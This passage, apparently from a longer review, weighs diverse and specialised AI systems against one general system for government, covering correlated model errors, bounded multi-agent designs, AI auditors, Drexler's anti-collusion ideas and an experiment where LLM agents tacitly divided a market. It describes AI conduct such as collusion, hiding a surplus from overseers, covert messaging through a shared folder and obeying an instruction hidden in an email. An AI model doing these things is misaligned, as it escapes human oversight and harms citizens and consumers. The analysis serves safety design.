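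Thompson illustrates the charge of triviality with six solvers, one for each face of a die, where each throw picks a solver. Fifty throws will probably produce a group that includes all six. In 10,000 throws, the best solver will almost certainly come up at least fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of it. The theorem then compares all six solvers with one of them, after assuming that all six together always succeed and that one alone sometimes fails. Thompson concludes that the theorem has no bearing on hiring, since nobody can pick fifty people from six applicants.

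Thompson's objection about copies is less damaging for AI, because a department can run fifty copies of one model. She notes that algorithms, unlike people, can duplicate each other exactly, and that ten copies of one algorithm told to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times. An orchestrator could give each copy a different wall, which would make the copies specialised but no more diverse. They would finish sooner, but if the algorithm chose the wrong paint for damp brick, every copy would make the same mistake.

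Thompson also criticises the simulation, pointing out that the best algorithm for the task checks all 2,000 points and that no team can beat it. She attributes the random group's success to randomness, which often improves algorithms, rather than to diversity. When she built groups with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

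*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) rejects most of Thompson's criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but accepts that her discussion of randomness is valuable. Grim, Singer and colleagues challenge even that discussion in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). They repeated the simulation with groups of nine on 1,000 different circles of random values. Random groups won in 97.6 per cent of the runs, with an average of 94.82 against 92.53. Grim and colleagues then chose groups whose members covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these groups did significantly better than random ones. This is good evidence that the range of a group's methods is what helps it. Hong and Page's measure of diversity doesn't track this range closely, which explains Thompson's result.

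Grim and colleagues nevertheless found that random groups can lose their advantage when expertise carries over from one problem to another, which matters more for government than the dispute over randomness. On a circle of random values, a solver that does well on one problem is no more likely than any other to do well on the next, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. To model expertise, Grim and colleagues smoothed the values so that neighbouring points were similar. With step lengths of up to 12, the best performers overtook the random groups once the randomly set values were more than about four points apart on average. Their lead was tiny, for example 0.760 against 0.756 at an average distance of six, and it disappeared when solvers could choose from a much wider range of step lengths.

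Problems of government are probably more like the smooth version, because releasing slightly more water usually changes the outcome only slightly. A team of the most skilled systems might therefore do as well as a more varied one. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models cannot reliably show when.

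The theorem also can't settle whether one very capable AI system would do better than many. It assumes that no single solver always finds the best answer, and supporters of a single general system deny this. If they are wrong, the theorem's reasoning gives some support to adding a different system, provided the new system can make progress where the first one gets stuck.

### "Many, not one"

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) apply this research to AI in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. They accept that AI may eventually exceed human intellectual ability, but expect the deepest discoveries to come from varied groups of AI agents rather than a single superintelligent one. They give three reasons.

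Singer and Garzino Demo argue that a varied group searches more widely. They cite the discovery of DNA's structure, where Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data provided constraints and James Watson and Francis Crick used different theoretical tools to develop them into a full model. This argument relies partly on Hong and Page, so it has the limits that Grim and colleagues found.

Varied groups are also slower to settle on a wrong answer. For decades, most researchers thought that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept studying bacteria, and by the 1980s they had shown that infection was the cause. This benefit doesn't depend on the Hong–Page theorem, but it takes time to appear. A region with three months of water left can keep running a second forecast, but it can't wait for the forecasters to agree before ordering a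 release of water.

The third benefit is that a group can have some members pursue accuracy and others pursue novelty. It is hard for one person or one model to do both well, since researchers who stay close to the evidence miss bold ideas, and those who chase bold ideas are often wrong. This kind of specialisation is by attitude rather than subject. In the drought region, one water system would propose unusual schedules and another would test them, but this is not a reason to have separate systems for water and farming.

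Singer and Garzino Demo think most of today's AI systems fall short of what they have in mind. The experts inside a mixture-of-experts model don't count, because they are trained together to reduce a single measure of error and so share blind spots. Asking one model to criticise its own answer is useful but limited. For example, if its training data left out a particular chemical interaction, the model will usually miss that interaction when it criticises its answer too.

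They suggest making agents differ by sampling their answers more randomly, giving them different roles, or building them with different data and architectures. What they say about roles is hard to reconcile with what they say about self-criticism. They claim that one model told to reason as an economist and again as a political theorist can provide the benefits of diversity, yet the model would have the same gap in its knowledge of the chemical in both roles. The two claims are compatible if roles help a model search in new directions but don't help it notice what it never learned. In that case, a government would need systems that were built differently to catch errors.

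Singer and Garzino Demo come closest to defending specialised systems when they discuss hierarchies, in which a lead agent divides a large task among agents for coding, reviewing literature and analysing data. They value this arrangement for keeping long projects coherent. They also warn that a cautious lead agent might suppress an unconventional idea before anyone could develop it, so the agent that makes specialisation work could also reduce diversity.

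The paper argues that disagreement causes friction and misunderstanding in human teams, while among AI agents it mostly just requires more computing, often a negligible amount. This seems right about hurt feelings, but it seems to dismiss misunderstanding too readily, since two systems can use the same word for different quantities. The paper offers no measurements of AI teams, and its case depends heavily on the assumption that different models make different mistakes.

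### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average was 60 per cent on the first leaderboard, where picking wrong answers at random would give 33 per cent. On the second, where most questions had ten options, it was 42.3 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent at random.

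More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This weakens the case that better models will make better committees. Kim and colleagues report that a parallel study by Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Another, by Wenger and Kenett, found that different language models give much more similar responses to creative tasks than different people do.

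Buying from several companies helps only a little. On the larger leaderboard, other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often than models from different companies, and a shared architecture added 7.6 points. On the smaller leaderboard, a shared company added 2.2 points. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the models.

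These figures may overstate how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to allow for this. It takes five answers from each model to every question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it measures the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. It then compares this share with what would be expected from the two models' error rates and from how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. Any agreement beyond that points to something the two models have in common, and not just to a misleading question.

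*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at 46 GPQA questions that four models from the GPT and Claude families had all answered. All four got the same six questions wrong, and the models tended to repeat the same wrong answer to shared misses when asked again. The sample is small. In one comparison of two models, both failed on only 12 questions, and their tendency to choose the same wrong answer was not statistically significant. The study's more modest conclusion, that agreement across model families is not in itself evidence of correctness, seems safe.

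The reason models make the same mistakes matters to someone choosing which models to buy, but not to someone relying on their verdict. Different training might fix a shared gap in knowledge, but it may not help with a question that misleads almost everyone.

Kim and colleagues show that when models share errors, the same people can be rejected everywhere. They had 20 language models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent. Some of this overlap is reasonable, since a weak applicant should do badly at every firm. But a farmer in the drought region who appealed against one system's refusal of relief should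 not assume that a different model would judge the case independently.

These studies used multiple-choice tests and CVs, not water plans, and many of the models tested are older than those a government would buy in late 2026. Even so, anyone who claims that two language models are independent should now have to provide evidence.

### What a majority of three is worth

Suppose the region runs three water systems and asks each whether a reservoir will fall below its safety level this month. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and the region goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2 per cent of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4 per cent of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The majority is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time, which reduces the error rate from 20 per cent to 10.4 per cent.

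Now suppose that in 60 per cent of cases the three systems in effect share a single verdict, which is right 80 per cent of the time, and that they are independent in the remaining cases. The majority is then right in

0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.896 = 0.838

or about 83.8 per cent of cases. Most of the benefit of having three systems has gone. (The 60 per cent here is an assumption about all cases. It isn't the figure from Kim and colleagues, which covers only questions that both models got wrong.)

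Adding more systems doesn't remove the errors they share. If each system is right 80 per cent of the time and they err independently, a majority of five will be right 94.2 per cent of the time, and a majority of a very large number will almost never be wrong. But if the systems share a single verdict in 60 per cent of cases and are independent in the rest, even a million of them can't be right more than 88 per cent of the time, because in the shared cases they are no better than one.

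Correlated error does even more damage to the region's ability to tell when a forecast might be wrong. Three independent systems all agree in 52 per cent of cases, and they are right in 98.5 per cent of those. An official could reasonably act on a unanimous forecast and ask the hydrologists to check only the rest. With the shared verdicts, the systems all agree in about 81 per cent of cases but are right in only 85 per cent of those. When they split two to one, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, so the official now learns very little from unanimity.

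A different kind of forecaster might help more than a third language model. Singer and Garzino Demo expect errors to be less correlated between systems with different architectures, though they don't measure this. The region could use a language model alongside a conventional simulation of river flow and a hydrologist, and check how often all three were wrong together about past droughts.

The farming system might be another check on the water forecast if its developers trained it separately on soil and crop records. It could detect that the ground was too dry for the expected rain to reach the reservoirs. Specialisation would then also provide some diversity, but only if the farming system's mandate let it see the water forecast and comment on it. If both systems ran on the same general model, this check would be little more useful than having the water system review its own forecast.

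## Whether limited systems that check one another are safer

A farming system that comments on the water forecast can catch an error before anyone acts on it. Supporters of the argument from safety go further and claim that a government with many limited AI systems would be less dangerous than one with a single powerful system, even if each limited system sometimes failed. The argument has three premises: a narrow system can do less harm than a general one, a fault in one system stays within its domain, and separate systems can check one another.

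One premise can hold without the others. For example, three systems might each be too weak to cause a disaster alone but still pass a mistake from one to the next without detecting it.

### Bounded multi-agent systems

Hyland and colleagues develop this argument in detail. They call an agent bounded, relative to some set of goals, when limits on its information, design, resources or permitted actions stop it from achieving all those goals perfectly or without giving anything up. Developers usually try to overcome such limits with more data and computing power. Hyland and colleagues want them to impose some limits on purpose, and to combine several bounded agents into a bounded multi-agent system that is broadly competent. They accept that this gives less general ability for the same amount of computing, but think the loss is worth it because developers can then restrict harmful abilities,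 isolate failures and verify what each part does.

Almost any part of an agent can have a limit. In the drought region, the government might restrict the water system like this:

| Limit on | Example for the water system |
|---|---|
| Information | It reads reservoir levels, river flows and household demand, but no farm accounts |
| Tools and permissions | It can move the sluices, but only within the assembly's daily limits |
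| Memory | It keeps 90 days of readings |
| Computation | It has ten minutes to plan each day's release |
| Goals | It loses points for large, sudden changes in flow |

The limit on the sluices is hard, so the system can't exceed it whatever it calculates, but the penalty for sudden changes is soft, so the system will still make them if the predicted gain outweighs the lost points.

A limit has to fit how a system makes decisions. Hyland and colleagues compare two chess programs, one that stores positions with the move that worked best from each, and one that searches ahead from the current position. Extra time per move helps only the program that searches, so a time limit would restrain only that program. Hyland and colleagues also leave open whether an agent can make up for one limit with its other resources. For example, a water system with too little time to plan next month's releases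 could leave itself notes and finish the plan over several days.

Each agent also has an interface, which defines the inputs it accepts, the outputs it returns, the tools it may use and the records it must keep. Interfaces help against what security researchers call the "lethal trifecta", where one agent has private data, reads untrusted material and can communicate freely with the outside world. If the farming system holds farmers' bank details, reads their emails and sends replies, someone could hide an instruction in an email to send out every farm's bank details, and the system might follow it. In a bounded design, the agent that reads the emails could only fill in a form with a farm number, a crop and the number of hectares lost, so no field could carry the hidden instruction. Another agent would look up the bank details and prepare the payment without ever seeing the email.

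Hyland and colleagues would also restrict the orchestrator. It might have a narrow mandate to pass tasks to other agents, follow allocation rules that outsiders can inspect, and refer safety-critical choices to people. Several independent orchestrators could check one another.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Hyland and colleagues acknowledge a debt to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind* (1986), which explained human intelligence as the product of many simple agents interacting. Their proposal is closer to Comprehensive AI Services, a model of advanced AI that the engineer Eric Drexler described in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler objected to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals. He expected a growing collection of services that could eventually perform any task, including developing new services. If a government needed a landslide forecaster,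 some services would ask officials what they wanted, and others would build the forecaster, test it and monitor it in use. The collection would be generally intelligent, although no single service would have to be.

Drexler thinks limited systems are safer because each job has an end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents pursuing a wide range of long-term goals would find it useful to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Drexler replies that this doesn't apply to a system that only has to translate one sentence. Extra resources wouldn't help it before the task ended, and developers can remove any effort it wastes on acquiring them by training it for efficiency.

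This kind of limit concerns time, and a narrow domain doesn't guarantee it. A water system told to keep the reservoirs full indefinitely has a narrow domain but an open-ended goal, which it could serve by hiding a surplus from the assembly. A system that produces tomorrow's release schedule and then stops has much less to gain from hiding anything. To get this protection, the assembly would have to specify in the mandate when the task ends.

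Drexler also distinguishes a narrow task from narrow knowledge. Good translation may require knowledge of history, sport or chemistry, but the system's task is still only to turn one text into another. He accepts that restricting knowledge can improve safety but doesn't think every safe system needs such restrictions. In government, too little knowledge can even be dangerous. For example, a water system that receives only river data can't account for a campsite below the dam.

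The main difference between the two proposals is that Drexler treats agents as one possible product among many, while Hyland and colleagues build with agents that plan and respond to incentives, partly because companies already use them. Using agents lets them borrow contracts, voting rules and reputation systems from human institutions, but it also brings in those institutions' problems, including collusion.

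### Whether narrow systems do less harm

A system with a narrow domain can still be dangerous. The water system could flood a village without any information about tax. Hyland and colleagues concede that some limits can also cause harm. An agent that can't plan far ahead may choose a policy that works this week but is disastrous by the end of the season. They also note that training a model on a narrow task can produce harmful behaviour on problems outside that task. It would therefore be better to compare a narrow system with a general one that had the same authority. If both could open the same sluices, the narrow system might be more dangerous.

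Narrow systems may also add up to a dangerous whole. Hyland and colleagues describe each agent's abilities on several scales, such as planning, coding and access to tools. In their model, each scale has a point beyond which the agent becomes unsafe. A general system needs high scores on every scale to cover all its tasks, so it's likely to pass some of those points. A team of specialists can have only the abilities that one task requires.

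Suppose a score above 8 on either planning or access is unsafe. One agent scores 7 on planning and 1 on access, and another scores 1 and 7. Neither exceeds the limit, and the pair together reaches only 7 on each scale. But if a clever plan combined with control of the sluices is enough to cause a flood, the pair is still dangerous. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and cite work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt on how adversaries can misuse combinations of models that are each safe.

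Their reply is to separate the things a harmful act requires. For example, one agent can have knowledge without authority, or propose an action that a different agent or a person must approve. In the drought region, the water system could write the release schedule while a simple controller refused to open the sluices until an engineer had signed it. This seems a good reply as long as the engineer really reads the schedule. But much of the safety then comes from dividing authority, which a government could do even if a very general model wrote the schedule.

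### How faults spread

If engineers can trace a failure to one component, they can repair or replace it while the others keep working. Hyland and colleagues count this among the main advantages of modular design. Fixing the component helps less when other systems have already acted on its faulty output.

Suppose a sensor sticks and the water system reports reservoirs at 40 per cent when they are at 30. The farming system tells farmers that they can plant another crop, and the budget system moves money out of the emergency fund. Neither system has malfunctioned, but both have passed on the error. Hyland and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which one agent's misaligned output affects the agents that read it and causes a chain of failures. The region could prevent this by cutting the connections between its systems, but then the farming system would give planting advice without data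 on how much water there was.

A single general system would have read the same faulty sensor. It might have done better, because it could have compared the reading with its own data on soil and rainfall. The advantage of separate systems is that engineers can check and record every result that passes from one to the next. If the records show where each figure came from, an official can find every decision that relied on the bad reading. Getting a similar list from the internal workings of a large model is very hard.

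Harm can also arise when no component is faulty. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the example of fishers who each gain by catching more but together destroy the stock, which none of them wanted. The farming system could cause similar harm by advising 500 farmers, one at a time, to pump more groundwater. The advice might be sound for each farm, yet the combined pumping could dry up wells across the valley.

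The orchestrator poses a further problem because every system's results pass through it, so its errors can affect all of them. If it also has all their data and can use all their tools, the region has in effect rebuilt the single general system. Hyland and colleagues agree, and their answer is the restrictions on orchestrators. In some fields they would also divide the orchestrator's work among several agents or institutions.

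Those restrictions have drawbacks. An orchestrator that sees only a one-line summary might send a report of a dry well to the farming system, when the well was an early sign that the town's own supply was failing. It would need more information to recognise the connection, and each extra permission makes it more like the system the design was meant to avoid. Hyland and colleagues also accept that some work, such as complex strategic planning, may not divide cleanly. They would give such work to more general agents, but cautiously and only where needed. Drought policy as a whole is probably work of this kind, so the region might still need one general system that sees most of the data and can recommend actions but not take them.

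### AI auditors in separate branches of government

Evans and colleagues want governments to build AI systems specifically to check other AI systems. They would give these auditors explicit values, such as transparency, equity and due process. The auditors would check the AI systems of private companies and of other branches of government, and those systems would check the auditors in turn.

One of their examples is a labour department whose AI audits a company's hiring algorithm for disparate impact, which happens when a rule that looks neutral excludes one group much more than others. The auditor could send the algorithm thousands of CVs that differed only in the applicant's age, then count the rejections at each age. In their other example, an AI in the judicial branch checks whether risk assessments by an executive agency's AI meet constitutional standards. This is harder because lawyers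 disagree about how much explanation the government owes someone a model has labelled dangerous. The judicial AI would have to adopt one of the disputed views, unless its developers had already chosen one during training.

Evans and colleagues think governments have little choice but to use AI auditors. Otherwise, they say, the US Securities and Exchange Commission will be sending business school graduates with Excel spreadsheets to catch collusion among AI-assisted trading platforms. Their point about speed and complexity is reasonable, but it shows only that human auditors need AI tools, not that an AI auditor should have powers of its own. They also report no trial of such an auditor.

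They add that the founders of the United States would have recognised the logic of their proposal. In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), one of the essays defending the new American constitution, James Madison argued that a written division of powers would not hold unless the officials in each branch had both the means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He also wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and to depend on them as little as possible for their pay.

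The AI version lacks the motive Madison relied on. A senator who defends the Senate's powers also defends her own importance, whereas an AI auditor has whatever objectives its developers gave it. This could be an improvement, since the auditor won't go easy on an agency in the hope of a job there. But the check is also easier to remove, because an administrator with the right password could rewrite the auditor's instructions in an afternoon. A president has no comparable way to change a judge whose rulings he dislikes.

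Madison's rule about appointments therefore matters even more for AI. If one procurement office in the executive buys, configures and pays for both the auditor and the system it audits, the two are only formally separate. Each branch would need to choose and control its own AI systems. The branches should preferably use different models too, since correlated errors could make an auditor miss the mistakes it is meant to find.

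It is also unclear how the systems would check one another. Madison's branches can block one another, for example by refusing to pass a law or by vetoing it. Evans and colleagues say their auditors would audit and evaluate, but they don't say what would happen after a bad result. In the drought region, an auditor that found the relief formula unfair to tenant farmers might only be able to publish a report, or the assembly could let it suspend the formula for a week while officials investigated.

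Separate bodies can also obstruct each other without correcting anything. Hendrycks recalls that in 2010 the US Department of Agriculture was campaigning to help the dairy industry by getting Americans to eat more cheese, while the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat, which meant less cheese. Each agency was doing its job, and neither campaign made the other more accurate.

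### Market division by language models

Checks fail in a different way when the systems that should oppose each other do better by leaving each other alone. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested whether language models would do this in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a copy of the same model, could both make products A and B. In every round the firms chose how much of each to produce, and the price of a product was

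p = 100 − Q/2

where Q is the total amount of that product from both firms. In the main version, one firm could make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. The agents had no way to send each other messages. They saw up to 15 rounds of past prices, market shares and profits, and could leave notes for themselves. Lin and colleagues told them to maximise long-run profit but didn't tell them that the game would end after 50 rounds.

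Under this formula, the firms can earn more by dividing the market. If each firm chooses the best quantities for a single round, the cheaper producer of each product makes about 47 units, the other makes about 27, and the price is about $63. Each firm earns roughly $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the product it can make more cheaply, it can sell 60 units at $70 and earn $1,800. A firm that broke this arrangement by making 20 units of the other product would earn an extra $200 that round. But if its rival responded by competing again, the firm would earn about $356 less in every later round than under the arrangement, so a patient firm keeps to its own product.

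In a typical run with the model GPT-4.1, the firms divided the market completely, with one seller for each product. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, was 72.6 per cent of what single-round competition would have produced. Lin and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Many divided the markets, but only a few restricted production enough to hurt consumers.

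Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents understood that returning to a market would provoke retaliation. In support of this, one GPT-4.1 firm's notes included a reminder to watch for "sudden retaliation". But the agents' instructions also said that making little or none of a product could be justified, especially when costs were high, which is a strong hint to drop the expensive one. Some of the specialisation was also efficient, because each product ended up with the firm that could make it more cheaply. Neither point easily explains why the GPT-4.1 firms still divided the market in a further run where the costs were $49 and $50. Lin and colleagues also say that agents never returned to a market they had left, but one firm running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote notes about doing so.

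This evidence comes from two firms, two products and models from 2024 and 2025, so it can't show how often AI systems in a government would collude. But it does reveal a problem with one of the safeguards Hyland and colleagues propose, monitoring the messages between agents for signs of collusion. These firms sent no messages, so an inspector would have had to infer the arrangement from prices and quantities.

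A divided market also looks much like a government with separate domains. If the water system never objects to the farming system's relief estimates, and the farming system never objects to the water releases, each may be keeping to its mandate, or they may have learned that criticism brings criticism in return. The second is more likely if officials score each system by how rarely others object to its work, because both then gain from silence. A one-way check avoids this, because the water system can't criticise an auditor in return if it never reviews the auditor's work. Someone else then has to check the auditor.

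### Drexler's case that collusion can be prevented

Drexler argues that designers can make collusion among AI systems fragile. He says collusion is easier when there are few systems, when they have similar histories and objectives, and when they make repeated decisions that everyone can observe. It is also easier if it can survive a few defectors, and if all the systems know that these conditions hold. He therefore recommends using many different systems, some to propose answers and others to criticise them, and giving each only the information its task requires. The designers would use fixed copies with no memory of earlier cases, so that no system could reward or punish another for what it did in those cases.

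In the market experiment, Lin and colleagues used two copies of one model, which met repeatedly and could work out each other's production from the market data. Drexler would expect collusion under those conditions, so the result doesn't count against his design. It doesn't confirm that the design works either, because the experiment didn't test it.

Drexler's strongest protection is to let any single critic expose a deception. Suppose each critic would go along with a deceptive plan half the time. Ten critics that decide independently will all go along with it only about once in a thousand cases, but ten copies that always decide alike will do so half the time. The rule also creates extra work. If each of ten independent critics wrongly objects to 5 per cent of sound plans, about 40 per cent of sound plans will draw at least one objection, and someone will have to look into them all.

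Some writers fear that superintelligent systems would collude even without contact, because each could infer that others like it existed and arrive at the same plan. Drexler answers that systems this capable would also infer that critics and competitors unlike themselves existed, and would see that collusion was risky. This is plausible for a large and varied group but much less so for a pair. Drexler also endorses AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's remark that the argument for robust collusion rests on assumptions nobody has made explicit. That is a fair complaint, but a government deciding whether to rely on AI auditors would want positive evidence that they don't collude.

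His case also applies mainly to systems that answer questions. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later adaptation of it, describes these systems as non-agentic parts of larger AI organisations, and examines what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely self-interested AI. A government can meet Drexler's conditions fairly easily when it wants a second opinion on a plan. It can start a fresh copy of an auditor for each case, show it only the relevant documents and then shut it down.

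Collusion is harder to prevent in daily administration. The water and farming systems deal with each other every morning for years, and they need to remember last week's water releases. Citizens have a right to see what the systems decide, but publishing those decisions also lets each system check whether the other has kept to an unspoken bargain. The region could still rotate its auditors and keep secret which decisions they will review.

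Using many agents does not by itself make a system safe. Even hundreds of supposedly isolated agents might find a way to exchange messages, for example through a folder they can all write to, and then act together. A designer who relies on isolation therefore has to test it, and keep testing it while the systems are in use.

### The AI Leviathan

Hendrycks proposes that AI systems, with human help, form an alliance to stop any one system from seizing control. He calls it an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state to which people give up power in return for protection. The idea draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of human groups. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male dominates the rest, but humans can band together against a would-be tyrant, and weapons let a weak person defeat a strong one. Hendrycks thinks such an alliance may be the best defence against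 an AI that is already malicious, because laws achieve little if nobody can enforce them.

The alliance works only while no member is stronger than all the others combined. If one company's system controlled 55 per cent of the available computing power, for example, the rest might not be able to stop it. Hendrycks thinks such concentration is a real danger, because power and wealth often end up very unevenly distributed. Dividing a government's work among twenty systems does little to prevent this if one of them runs the computers that the others depend on.

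He also sees that systems which can unite against a rogue AI could unite against people. He suggests making the AI systems depend on humans, much as the algae in a coral reef depend on the coral for shelter and supply it with food in return. He doubts that this would last, because AI systems might get more done without people, and competition would favour those that escaped the arrangement. He concludes that a group of AIs with different goals is plausibly less risky than one powerful AI, but brings risks of its own.

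Drexler would give systems no information about one another so that they can't conspire, while Hendrycks would build infrastructure that lets them cooperate openly. The region could compromise by routing alarms through people. If the farming system detected that the water system was draining a reservoir, it could alert an engineer on duty but not the budget system, and the engineer could close the sluices by hand. The systems would then have no private channel to misuse. The response would be slower, though, and if the river were rising fast, the engineer might have only a few minutes to decide which system was right.

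## What pushes AI systems toward specialising and toward generality

Safety is only one reason for a government to use specialised systems, and it may not be the deciding one, because developers build systems they can sell and departments want systems that work at a price they can afford. Cost and performance sometimes favour narrow systems and sometimes broad ones, and several of the reasons why people specialise hardly apply to machines.

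### Why people specialise

People specialise mainly because learning takes time. Someone who spends ten years becoming a surgeon can't spend those years learning tax law. Practice also improves skill, so a surgeon who operates every day gets better than one who operates twice a year. And attention is limited, so people who keep switching between jobs lose time and make mistakes.

Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, add that specialists have more reason to learn, because a full-time surgeon gets more use out of each new technique. They think most differences in skill come from specialising, so they assume all workers start with the same abilities.

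Much of this changes when knowledge is easy to copy. Training a large model can take months and cost a lot, but copying it costs very little. If one copy can do hydrology, all the copies can. Developers can also use what one copy learns at work to train the next version of all of them. A government therefore doesn't have to choose which copies will become hydrologists, as it does when it trains school-leavers.

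Limited attention remains a problem in a different form. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and it often misses things in long texts. Each answer also uses computing power that could have gone to another task. Copying a model does not give the copy access to private files or prove that it works well in a particular domain.

### Becker and Murphy's model

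Becker and Murphy imagine a team of n workers who share out a job equally, where every task has to get done. Each worker does 1/n of the tasks and can therefore spend n times as long on each one. Workers use part of that time to learn the task and the rest to do it, and the learning makes everyone more productive. Output per worker is

B = A · H^γ · n^θ

Here H is general knowledge, γ measures how much that knowledge helps, θ measures how much learning a particular task helps, and A is a constant. If θ were zero, specialising would bring no gain.

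Larger teams are also harder to coordinate. Members may shirk, demand a bigger share by threatening to hold up the work, or misunderstand one another. Specialisation should therefore grow until the gain from adding another member equals the loss from extra coordination problems. Adam Smith thought the size of the market set the limit, because a small village can't keep a full-time nail-maker busy. Becker and Murphy think coordination problems more often limit specialisation in modern economies. For example, most paediatricians don't specialise in one childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors.

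*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI agents. It compares designs that differ by one agent to see whether the extra agent's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

Suppose a government divides its work among n AI systems, and the net output of each is 100√n − 10n. The first term is the gain from specialising, and the second is the cost of coordination. One more system adds about 50/√n to the gain and 10 to the cost, and these are equal when n is 25. The best number changes a great deal if the terms change:

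| Situation | Net output per system | Best number of systems | Net output at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100√n − 10n | 25 | 250 |
| Coordination costs half as much | 100√n − 5n | 100 | 500 |
| Learning a narrow task adds little | 100n^0.1 − 10n | 1 | 90 |
| Both changes | 100n^0.1 − 5n | 2 | about 97 |

Coordination could take less work if, for instance, the farming system received the water system's figures in a format it could use immediately. Replacing √n with n^0.1 reduces θ from 0.5 to 0.1. This represents a world where a system gains little skill by concentrating on one domain, because every copy already has the knowledge. Dividing the work among 25 systems would then use up more than it produced.

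AI may well bring both changes at once. In this example, losing the gains from learning matters far more, and the coordination term would have to fall from 10n to about 0.55n before 25 systems were best again. The numbers are invented, but they show why easy communication between AI systems doesn't by itself mean there will be many specialists.

Becker and Murphy also argue that specialisation increases as general knowledge grows. Probably no more than 15 per cent of American physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 per cent when they wrote. But another of their examples suggests that AI could reverse this trend. Training one person in both economics and law avoids some of the work of coordinating two specialists. People combine economics with law more often than with medicine, because a medical degree takes much more investment than a law degree. Each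 copy of a general model has knowledge of both fields with almost no additional investment.

### Comparative advantage when chips are scarce

Even if one AI system were better than another at everything, it might still make sense to use both. The economist David Ricardo showed this for countries with his theory of comparative advantage. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the theory was already about non-human agents, and use it to argue for specialised machines.

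Suppose the drought region has two chips, one running a large model and the other a small one. In an hour, the large model can produce 60 water forecasts or process 120 relief claims. The small model can produce 10 forecasts or process 60 claims. There are 60 claims to process. If the large model processes them, it has half an hour left for 30 forecasts, and the small model adds 10, for a total of 40. If the small model processes the claims, the large model can produce 60 forecasts. The region gets 20 more forecasts by giving the claims to the small model, even though the large one processes them twice as fast.

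This argument is weaker when the workers are software. Ricardo assumed that workers stayed in their own country, but the region can delete the small model and run the large one on both chips. The region would then process the claims and produce 90 forecasts. Comparative advantage is a reason to give work to an inferior system only if something stops the region from using the better one, such as an old server that can't fit the large model or a limit on licences.

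The case for small models is stronger when they can do the same work with less computing time. If the small model could process 300 claims an hour, it would finish the region's 60 in twelve minutes. The large model could use the remaining time on both chips to produce 108 forecasts. Governments therefore have a reason to use small, specialised models for large volumes of routine work, provided the models are accurate enough.

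### Why separate systems may persist

Legal limits on combining data can keep systems separate even when one model could do all the work. If the law forbids officials from combining farm accounts with tax records, the farming and budget systems need separate data access, even if they run on the same model. A statute may also give water decisions to a particular authority, which can't transfer them to another department just because a merged system would be cheaper.

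Liability probably favours narrow uses as well. A supplier can test a system for scheduling irrigation and promise to keep its errors within set limits, but would be much more reluctant to guarantee a system that handles anything an official might ask. Procurement has a similar effect because departments have their own budgets and contracts, and each contract describes a particular job. This can keep systems separate long after the good reasons for separating them have gone.

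Many systems also belong to others, so the region can't merge them with its own. A farm's irrigation system works for the farmer, and the electricity company's forecaster works for the company. Because these owners have different interests, the coordination costs that Becker and Murphy describe, such as hold-ups and misleading information, could be as serious as they are among people.

Law can also make general models more attractive. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that the European Union's AI Act restricts some specialised models more than models that claim general abilities. They compare this to letting a general practitioner operate on eyes more freely than an ophthalmologist. The analogy is a little unfair, because a regulator may have good reason to be strict about a narrow system that makes dangerous decisions. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues are right that a system shouldn't escape scrutiny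 just because its makers haven't said what it is for.

### El-Mhamdi and colleagues' case for specialised machines

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* begins with objections to specialisation among people. Workers who repeat one small task all day get bored and can lose their sense of purpose. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that algorithms don't have these problems, so a major objection to dividing up human work doesn't apply to algorithms.

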